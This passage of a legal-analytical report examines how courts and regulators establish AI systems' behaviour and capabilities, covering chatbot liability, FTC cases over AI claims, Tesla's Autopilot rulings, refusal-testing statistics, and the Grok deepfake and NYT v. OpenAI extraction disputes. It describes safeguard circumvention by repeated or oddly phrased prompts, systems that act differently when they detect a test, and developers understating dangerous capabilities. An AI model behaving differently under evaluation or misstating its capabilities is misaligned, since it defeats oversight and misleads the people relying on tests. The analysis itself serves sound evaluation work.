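Air Canada took the opposite position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could apply after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

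Moffatt needed no evidence about the chatbot beyond a screenshot of its answer. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The result did not depend on how autonomously the chatbot had composed the answer.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had the harder problem of deciding what a firm knew about trades made by its program. After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, the trading firm B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were void for mistake, so the court had to consider what B2C2 had known. But programs had made the trades on both sides, and no person knew about them at the time. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program up to the trades, because the program was deterministic,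 meaning that the same inputs would always give the same outputs. The programmer had chosen a fallback price for times when market data ran out. The trial judge heard his evidence, which Quoine's lawyers could challenge, and accepted that he had not set that price to exploit a mistake. This contested finding was about the programmer's state of mind and hardly at all about the software.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have considered how an honest trader would have reacted on discovering the trades. His approach might work better for AI systems based on language models, because the programmer may have had no relevant belief to discover. Nobody writes these systems' responses in advance, and the same request can produce different results. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat a computer with "a mind of its own".

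*Amazon v. Perplexity*, filed in California in November 2025, is about an AI agent that shops for a customer. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's browser, Comet, enters customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passes itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replies that the agent acts for the customer, who has given permission. The dispute is mostly about whose permission counts, so a judge could resolve much of it without deciding how independently the agent shops.

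### A reviewer who approves 99% of recommendations

Suppose an insurer's software recommends granting or refusing claims, and an employee reviews 10,000 recommendations a year. She accepts 9,900 of them, typically after six seconds each. A claimant's lawyer would call this rubber-stamping, and the insurer would reply that she usually agrees with the software because it is very good.

An override rate of 1% doesn't show whether the reviewer or the software made the decisions. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, she could be catching every error. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it made 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions and she caught at most 100. The share of errors she catches can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, so the override rate means little until someone has measured how often the software is wrong. A high override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. The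 European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, advises against using a system that needs frequent correction.

The checklist also suggests planting false recommendations to see whether reviewers notice. If the insurer added 100 clearly wrong recommendations to the queue and the reviewer approved 92, that would be strong evidence that she was not really checking. The insurer could measure the software's influence by hiding its recommendations in a random sample of claims. If she refused 30% of those claims and 59% of comparable claims with the recommendation on screen, the software would account for about 29 percentage points of the higher refusal rate. This second experiment comes closest to showing whether the software caused the refusals, and none of the courts above had evidence of this kind.

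The time a reviewer needs depends on the case. Six seconds is too short to read a 40-page medical file but long enough to see that a policy expired last year, so the Dutch authority's draft guidance doesn't specify an ideal time. Records of review time may also be misleading, since they usually show how long a page was open, and the reviewer may have read the file in another program. An insurer worried about litigation could also easily make its staff wait a minute before clicking, even if they don't spend that minute reviewing the case.

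Screen design helps explain the other figures. The Dutch guidance warns that people anchor on whatever they see first, and cites research in which assessors were more likely to judge something a risk when the screen displayed a risk score. It also describes Polish employment offices where staff rarely overrode an algorithm's result because the system recorded every change and they feared punishment. If our reviewer can approve with one click but has to justify each override to a manager, her 99% may reflect worry about her job more than agreement with the software.

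The same figures would have different value under each legal test:

| Test | What the claimant needs | What the reviewer's figures would add |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as in Uber | No meaningful review of the claimant's own case | Six seconds on that file is strong evidence. Examples of real overrides would help the company. |
| Article 22, as in SCHUFA | Heavy reliance on another firm's score | The 99% rate matters most, especially among refusals. |
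| Agency, as in Mobley | An employer that delegated the rejecting | The 99% rate is good evidence about that employer, but not about other customers or about bias. |
| Contract, as in Lokken | No real decision by a doctor | Review times and the reviewer's qualifications matter most. |
| Review of an official's decision, as in Mehrara | An officer whose judgement the software constrained | General rates add little. The screen may show what the officer could not see. |
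| Class action, as in Huskey | One practice that affected everyone | 99% across all staff suggests a common practice. Rates from 60% to 99% suggest discretion. |

A claimant under Article 22 would still have to show that the averages apply to her own claim. Suppose that 9,800 of the 9,900 approvals took under ten seconds. If the reviewer approved a recommendation to refuse her claim, and nothing else is known about it, there is about a 99% chance that this approval also took under ten seconds. That is well above "more likely than not", but the timestamp on her own file, which the insurer has, would be better evidence.

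## Claims about capability made to buyers and investors

When a customer or investor complains that an AI product falls short of its advertising, three facts are easily confused: how well the system performed, what customers took the seller's words to mean, and what the seller knew at the time. A seller may honestly repeat a wrong figure, and a literally true statement may still mislead most readers. Fraud cases depend heavily on what the seller knew. Under US advertising law, a regulator can often win without proving how well the product works.

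### Proof before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a seller who makes an objective claim without adequate evidence, even if the claim is true. In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasons that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies that they have a "reasonable basis" for it. If they have none, the implied statement is false and the advertisement is deceptive.

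A seller must have evidence for a claim before the advertisement runs. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the tests it mentions.

This rule makes the regulator's job much easier. To prove that a car with driver-assistance software is no safer than a human driver, for example, the FTC would need crash rates for comparable drivers on comparable roads. JURIST's *Machine Driver Vs. Human Driver in Possible FTC Action Against Tesla* (2021) explains that the agency would only have to show that Tesla lacked reliable scientific evidence when it advertised. The FTC can demand the seller's evidence but must still prove that it is inadequate, which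 is easy if the seller has none. The approach suits AI products particularly well because a company may replace the model before anyone can test it, but the evidence it held at launch doesn't change.

A seller who made a claim without enough evidence can't usually fix that by running tests afterwards. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was as weak as it looked, and how broad an order should be. If the FTC charges that the claim is false, evidence from any date is admissible. A reader who wants to know whether a product works should therefore check which charge the FTC brought.

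### Four FTC settlements

The FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of making both unsubstantiated claims and false or misleading ones. According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and hired no attorneys to check its legal work. The agency called the claim of equal performance unsubstantiated, so it didn't have to decide how good a human lawyer is. In its letters to members of the public, the FTC listed two other claims as false or misleading, including that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website from an email address alone. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

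Workado advertised a detector that could tell AI-generated text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) puts the underlying model's accuracy at about 53% on non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC's complaint alleged that the model's developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, whereas Workado's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other plain text. Workado had not built the model or tested it on such text, and relied on results that the developers had published online. The complaint cites those same results as evidence against Workado, so the FTC apparently did not need to run its own test.

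Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* describes the 53% figure as "a hair better than a coin toss". That is right if 53% is the detector's accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text. But the FTC's analysis describes it as the accuracy on AI-generated text alone. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would classify 76% of an even mix correctly, which is much better than a coin toss but far below 98%. The complaint, however, refers to a mix of human and AI text, which favours the coin-toss reading.

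The settlement requires Workado to have evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any future claim. Timeliness matters because a detector that recognises last year's AI writing may miss this year's. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

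The FTC settled two similar cases in late 2024. In one, it alleged that Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, had exaggerated how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. A single miss disproves a claim to catch every weapon, but it can't be used to estimate how often the scanners fail. Buyers would need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, since a school can catch more knives by setting the scanner to stop more people.

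IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company had no adequate evidence for the claim about bias. The company's records should establish how many people the images showed. To check the claim about bias, someone would have to measure error rates separately for each group.

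All four companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

### One error in 100,000

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the software made up. The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, and the settlement contains no court finding. If Pieces advertises such figures again, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculated them.

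A regulator could learn a lot about how well supported this claim is by asking how many summaries Pieces had checked. If the rate is per summary, the checkers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. The company would also need a definition of "severe" and some evidence that its checkers noticed errors. About 3,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations could support a more modest claim, such as a rate below 1 in 1,000.

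### What the founder of Nate knew

Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought parallel cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. They allege that he raised more than $40 million from investors by saying that the app worked without human intervention, when contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Prosecutors put the real automation rate at "effectively zero".

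The companies accused of letting software make decisions wanted to show that their employees were involved, whereas Saniger is accused of hiding human workers. His investors could have checked by asking for a random sample of orders and records showing whether a person or software completed each one. Payroll records would also have helped, since a company that automates nearly every purchase has little need for hundreds of people to make them.

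But a low automation rate is not enough to prove fraud, because a founder might sincerely believe an engineer's mistaken report that the software was handling most orders. Prosecutors must therefore prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Saniger knew his statements were false, while the SEC's civil case has a lower standard of proof. The indictment alleges that he restricted employees' access to the automation figures. If he did, that is better evidence of what he knew than any test of the app would be.

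Investors may also lose because the seller claimed less than they thought. Investors sued Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over statements about the safety of the company's self-driving technology. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the court read Musk as saying that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it, not that the technology alone drives more safely than a person. Testing the first claim would mean comparing drivers with and without the software, while testing the second would require the car to drive without help.

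### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla contested a case about its product names through to a decision. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began the case with its *Accusation* (2022), objecting to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Law Commentary's *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* explains that Tesla's features are at Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, where a licensed driver must stay in control. California counts a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above.

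At a 2024 hearing, Tesla argued that its many disclosures told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). In making both arguments, Tesla more or less conceded that the cars couldn't yet drive themselves, so the DMV could concentrate on Tesla's language. Before the five-day hearing in July 2025, Electrek (2025) reported that the witnesses would include an investigator who had examined the advertising and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor testifying about the vocabulary of driving automation.

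The administrative law judge, who hears cases about government licences, issued a proposed decision on 20 November, and the DMV adopted its findings on 16 December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had examined Tesla's marketing and surveys of how people understood it, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge found that "Autopilot" was not unambiguously false, but that a reasonable person could take it to mean the car did not need their constant attention. Tesla had also written that the system "is designed to be able to conduct" trips with no action by the driver. The judge rejected Tesla's explanation that this described a future intention, because the sentence was in the present tense.

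These findings came out of a contested proceeding, but they are little evidence of how well the cars drove. A car that completed 99 of 100 trips unaided could still be Level 2, because the driver would have to be ready to take over on the remaining trip. An evaluator would want to know how often drivers had to intervene and on which roads, but the DMV could prove its case without that information.

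The evidence about what customers understood is less clear. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019) reports that almost half the respondents to a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded non-profit, thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot. Sumagaysay's *Study* (2019) adds that the institute asked 2,005 drivers about several names, and "Autopilot" did worst for every behaviour measured. Some people would probably think hands-off driving safe whatever the system was called, so the comparison between names is better evidence that "Autopilot" itself suggests too much. It is weaker evidence about Tesla owners, who may have read the manual or learned from using the car.

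Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". But in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla sued to overturn the decision, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* counters that Tesla's own polling expert had found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused, and also cites the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a fatal-crash case. If Electrek describes the poll correctly, it weakens Tesla's argument, although "partly confused" could range from a vague impression to a belief that the driver can sleep.

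Electrek predicted that the DMV's decision could help Tesla buyers who were suing in federal court. The buyers allege that Tesla falsely advertised cars sold since October 2016 as having all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Their suit includes claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). To establish fraud, buyers generally must prove that the seller knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, but carelessness is enough for negligent misrepresentation.

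The trial judge had let the buyers sue as a group because thousands of them had probably seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned that order because the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the hardware was adequate, and the buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). The DMV's finding about what a reasonable person would think doesn't help the buyers much with this problem, because a buyer who never visited the website can't have relied on it. The DMV's judge refused to order compensation because nobody had established a measurable financial loss.

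### When a developer understates a capability

A developer may also have reasons to understate what its system can do. For example, it might tell business customers that its model cannot break into computer networks, to reassure them or to avoid regulation. This is an objective claim about a product, so the developer would need a reasonable basis for it, just as Workado needed one for its claim of 98% accuracy.

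Under its factors, the FTC would probably require strong evidence in such a case, because a false claim could have severe consequences. If the developer had tried ten break-ins with simple prompts and all of them had failed, the model might still succeed as often as one time in four under the same conditions, and more often with better elicitation. If experts consider skilled elicitation necessary, the developer's evidence would be inadequate, and the FTC could say so without showing that the model can hack anything.

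The rule about timing also suits a field in which testers keep finding new abilities. A developer that tested carefully before release would have a reasonable basis for its claim, even if a customer found a better prompt a month later. It would lose that basis if it repeated the claim after learning of the prompt.

The rule is less useful against a developer that chooses its words carefully. "We found no evidence that the model can break into networks" may be literally true even if the developer tested the model briefly and poorly. The FTC could respond that reasonable readers would assume serious testing, and that a seller must have the amount and type of evidence its advertisement communicates. The FTC would then need evidence of how readers understood the statement, such as a survey.

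A developer could also say nothing. The FTC (1983) policy on deception covers omissions as well as statements, but only omissions likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. Someone buying a writing assistant may not care whether it can also hack, and the likely victims of any hacking may not be customers. A strict rule about claims could even discourage developers from publishing test results, because they would have to support each one.

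Statements in a safety report or to a government agency may also fall outside advertising law if they aren't aimed at buyers, although other laws may apply. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges in part that the company misled the public, may show how far consumer protection law extends to statements about safety. The substantiation rule could apply to a developer that tells its customers "our model can't do this" without having tested it properly, but it would not by itself require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities or disclose the ones it finds.

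## Proving that a system can or cannot do something

A single example can refute a developer's claim that its model can't do something. If a customer records the model doing it once, the model can do it, at least under the conditions of the recording. Refusals and failures don't prove inability in the same way, because a model that has failed a thousand times might succeed on the next attempt or with a better prompt.

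A tribunal would still want to know that the recording is genuine, which version of the system produced the output and how much of the work the person did. It may also have to rule out luck. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random will be right about once in 10,000 attempts, and a video of the one correct guess would be no evidence that it can crack codes. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for longer output, since a system would not produce three verses of a particular song by chance.

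### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers ask a system 300 times for something it should refuse, and it refuses every time. If the system would comply with a fraction *p* of such requests in the long run, and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 refusals is (1 − *p*)^300. This is about 5% for *p* = 1% and lower for any higher *p*, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* tests with no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

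A developer whose system passes 300 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. If the public then sends the system a million similar requests, it could fail on as many as 10,000 of them.

The developer could fairly object that 1% is pessimistic, and that a civil court asks only what is more likely than not. Someone who started by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely would conclude, after 300 tests without a failure, that there was an even chance the true rate was above 0.23%. A rate of 0.23% would still mean about 2,300 failures in a million requests. This figure depends on the starting assumption, and a developer with good engineering reasons to expect a very low rate could argue for a smaller one.

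Tests are often less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 different requests and sent each one ten times, and the system nearly always treats the same wording in the same way, the results count as closer to 30 independent tests than 300. The bound is then about 10%.

Even a correct bound covers only the kind of request that the testers sent, because the calculation treats future requests as random draws from the same pool. For example, all 300 tests might be in plain English, while one user in a thousand phrases the request in an odd way that always works. A million requests would then include 1,000 successes of a kind the testers never tried, and more once other users learned the phrasing. The bound also fails if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

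People who want a forbidden output try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### A video made after the denial

In the Dutch case *Offlimits v. xAI*, one video was used to challenge a claim of impossibility. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that can also generate images and is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X let its users edit posted pictures with Grok, and many used it to make people appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In January, xAI announced new safeguards. Offlimits, a Dutch centre against online sexual abuse, thought the safeguards didn't work and applied for interim relief against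 xAI and two companies that run X.

The companies' lawyers wrote to Offlimits that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok currently allowed intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. On 9 March 2026, after the two sides had met, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video that put the person in a sexualised setting. It gave the court screenshots. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent.

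Amsterdam's district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. The judge reasoned that a video made on the day of the denial created reasonable doubt about the companies' assurances. The judgment's account of the facts, however, quotes the denial from a letter of 6 March. This discrepancy matters little, because the companies maintained their denial at the hearing on 12 March.

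The companies had also said both that Grok could not be made to produce child sexual abuse material and that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. These claims are inconsistent, and the second is much easier to defend, because no amount of testing could have established the first. The judge also saw no reason why the January measures should cover Grok on X and on its website but, apparently, not the separate Grok app.

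In reply to the video, the companies said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok on X had refused. The judge found this insufficient, and an evaluator would probably agree. Grok can respond differently to the same prompt, and xAI could have changed the system in between, so a later refusal doesn't rule out an earlier success. The companies had, however, asked on 9 March for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, which anyone would need to repeat the test properly. Offlimits sent them examples on 11 March, a day before the hearing.

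The evidence about children was weaker. Offlimits submitted images of a fictitious girl who, it said, was about 14. The judge considered one of them clearly sexualised but could not determine the age of a fictitious person, and left open whether the image was illegal. In their own testing, the companies had not tried prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because such prompts are forbidden. The judge thought this was hard to reconcile with their certainty that such prompts could never work.

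Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, summarises the outcome by saying that the companies failed to demonstrate that their measures worked. That is a provisional finding about safeguards. The video showed that the safeguards could fail, but a single failure is possible whether they block 99.9% of attempts or hardly any. The estimate of 3 million images is evidence of how often Grok produced such images in ordinary use, but it covers the days before xAI strengthened the safeguards. If xAI had claimed only to block nearly all attempts, the video would not have contradicted it, and Offlimits would have needed a long series of recorded attempts to disprove the claim. Offlimits might still have won, since the judge treated even the one video as a breach of the depicted person's rights.

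The judge banned xAI from generating or distributing nonconsensual sexual images in which Grok undresses people living in the Netherlands, and from producing or distributing in the Netherlands anything Dutch law treats as child pornography. The X companies may not offer Grok on X while xAI breaks these bans, although for X Corp., the American company, this applies only to the undressing ban. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it doesn't comply, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the undressing ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the ruling the first binding European injunction of its kind against an AI image generator. Dutch law allows four weeks to appeal such an order, but no appeal appears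 to have become public.

According to the judge, the companies will pay nothing if they make the images impossible, as they say they have. But xAI can't prove by testing that it has complied, even though Offlimits can prove a breach with one output. xAI can only explain its measures, which the order also requires it to do in writing. An English court may face a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Test results for one version of Grok would be limited evidence about the next, so a court checking a permanent safeguard would have to ask for new tests after each major update.

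### Ordinary use or manipulation?

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and attached more than 100 pages of examples. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's response that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports that OpenAI meant "deceptive prompts" that it said broke its terms of use. The Times's side replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

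Whether the prompts were deceptive hardly matters to the question of capability. Odd prompts are a normal part of testing what a system can do, and if ChatGPT supplied several paragraphs of an article, it was able to reproduce them, however strange the request.

The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models* reproduces a passage from OpenAI's filing that contains a better objection. OpenAI says the newspaper had to feed ChatGPT parts of the articles it wanted back. If a tester pastes in ten paragraphs and gets an eleventh, only the eleventh is evidence that the model can reproduce the article. A tester could check whether the prompts supplied the text by running similar prompts, with web access switched off, on articles published after the model's training ended. If the model appeared to reproduce those articles too, the text must have come from the prompts.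 OpenAI also says that nearly all the passages were already on several public websites, which may explain how the model learned them but isn't evidence against its ability to repeat them.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let much of the case continue, citing the newspaper's many examples (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025)). He was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he did not decide whether the prompts were fair. Almost a year later, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)). The request was reasonable, because nobody can work out how often such prompts succeed without a count of the failed attempts.

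By September 2026 the argument was largely about rates. OpenAI relies on four kinds of test in its request for summary judgment against the Times and other news publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The figures are OpenAI's own account of the evidence, and the court has made no finding on them.

| Test | Result, according to OpenAI | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
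| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions | Propensity, with safeguards in place |
| He sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | None in more than 68,000 outputs | Behaviour on that kind of prompt |
| He sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of the text | Capability, with some elicitation |
| Publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of the text of those | Capability, with heavy elicitation |

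The two sides nearly agree on the first result. OpenAI's expert found a rate of 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000, and the experts for the Times and the Daily News newspapers found 0.00011%. The longest matches the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. These figures support OpenAI's claim that people rarely get articles out of ChatGPT.

But most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking for a news article. If, for example, one conversation in 10,000 included such a request, the sample would contain 2,000 of them, and 24 reproductions would be a rate of 1.2%. A judge interested in lost subscriptions would want to know both this rate, which describes what happens when a reader tries to avoid paying for the newspaper, and the lower rate across all uses of ChatGPT.

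The publishers, writing as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that OpenAI skewed the sample by deleting and substituting conversations, and they want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. A magistrate judge has separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs could help separate the model's tendencies from the filter's effect.

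The clean result on 710 articles is also weaker evidence than 68,000 outputs might suggest. Each article accounts for almost a hundred outputs, which all depend on whether the model learned that article's text, so the number of articles is the safer figure to use for *n*. The upper bound is then about 0.4% of articles. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), so up to about 45,000 could be reproducible with the same kind of prompt.

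OpenAI describes the adversarial techniques as ones that no ordinary user would think of, which is a good reason to ignore them when estimating propensity. But as evidence of capability they count against OpenAI, because its own expert extracted some of the text. The 2.3% average also doesn't show how the extracted text was distributed. Every article could have yielded a sentence or two, or one article could have yielded 44% of its text and the other 18 nothing.

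The evidence from both sides suggests that the system can reproduce parts of some articles but seldom does. Whether this helps OpenAI depends on the legal question. A strange prompt that gets the model to reproduce article text is good evidence for a claim that the model retained the articles, but ordinary use matters much more for a claim that ChatGPT takes the newspapers' readers. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing what its models learned in training with what ChatGPT finds by browsing the web. Judge Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November 2026.

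### Does the model contain copies?

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The Munich Regional Court's case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerned nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics and received recognisable versions. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to produce.

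The court rejected both arguments. The lyrics had been in the training data, the outputs matched them, and the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Cen and colleagues describe litigants arguing for deeper access to a system on the grounds that several internal explanations can fit the same outputs, and only some of them matter for liability. In a case about lyrics, the obvious alternative to memorization is that the chatbot looked the song up online. A tester can rule this out by switching off web search, and then it is hard to see where the words could come from except the parameters. Whether words stored in the parameters are a "copy" is a legal question that further testing wouldn't answer.

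*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided by the High Court in London a week earlier, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability had trained it on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model which doesn't store the works, and never has, is not an infringing copy.

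GEMA proved, against OpenAI's denial, that nine texts could be recovered from the model. Getty didn't argue that the finished model stored its photographs, so the London judge never had to decide whether a determined tester could extract one. The works were also different. Popular lyrics appear on a great many web pages, and models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, whereas a typical agency photograph may have appeared there only once or a few times.

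The courts also interpreted different laws. In Munich, it was enough that the parameters held the lyrics in a form that a simple request could retrieve, even without a separate file of the lyrics. In London, the judge accepted that an "infringing copy" could be intangible, such as a model, but it had to have contained a copy at some point. Getty could not succeed merely by showing that Stability had copied photographs to train the model.

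These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court's reasoning depended on matching outputs. If Getty had recovered a recognisable photograph from Stable Diffusion, the English judge would have had to decide whether the model stored it. OpenAI could appeal the Munich judgment, and Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on the copyright point.

GEMA proved that a version of ChatGPT could produce nine particular songs. Simple requests were enough, so the evidence is also relevant to propensity. An ordinary user who asked that version for one of those songs would have had a fair chance of getting it. The evidence can't support an estimate for other songs, because GEMA did not pick the nine at random.

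Getty's trade mark claim depended more on ordinary use. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted Getty or iStock watermark, and the judge wanted evidence that this had happened to real users in the UK. She found that it had with some early versions, and that there was limited infringement. She had no evidence that even one UK user had received a watermark from the later versions, so the claim failed for those. This doesn't establish that the later versions cannot produce one.

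### Demonstrations in front of a judge

A judge who has seen only screenshots may want to watch the system being tested. But if the system refuses once in the courtroom, the judge learns little, since a system that complies 95% of the time would still refuse one time in twenty. If it complies, the judge knows that it can, but not how often it does. The party giving the demonstration may have tried hundreds of prompts beforehand and brought the one that worked. Choosing a prompt this way is acceptable when the dispute is about capability, as long as the other side can examine the prompt, but it would be misleading in a dispute about ordinary behaviour.

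The parties could make a demonstration much more informative by agreeing in advance on the model version, account type, settings, wording of the requests and number of attempts. They would then record every attempt, including the failures, with experts from both sides present. They could include some requests with known answers to check that the set-up works. In the Dutch case, the judge would have learned far more about the safeguards from 300 attempts with Offlimits' prompts on each version of Grok than from one video and one reported refusal.

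When a party offers an experiment to show what happened, American courts generally require that its conditions be substantially similar to those of the event. This requirement is hard to meet if the developer has since updated the model or added a filter. If the new version performs the task, that suggests the old one probably could too, unless the update made the model more capable. A refusal by the new version is weak evidence about the old one, because the developer may have fixed the problem after the complaint. The court would do better to have both sides test a copy of the original version, if the developer kept one.

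Sometimes nobody can lawfully demonstrate the capability. The companies in the Dutch case had a legitimate reason not to test prompts about children, and Offlimits would have taken a serious legal risk by trying to get stronger evidence. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised testers to check whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material, which could give courts evidence that private litigants can't safely collect. For hacking, testers can use their own practice network, but the tribunal would then need evidence about how closely it resembled the real one.

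## Logs, crash data and written reasoning as evidence

To establish what an AI system did on a particular occasion, a tribunal needs records made at the time, and the company that built the system often holds the best ones. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it didn't have the most important file.

### The crash and the missing file

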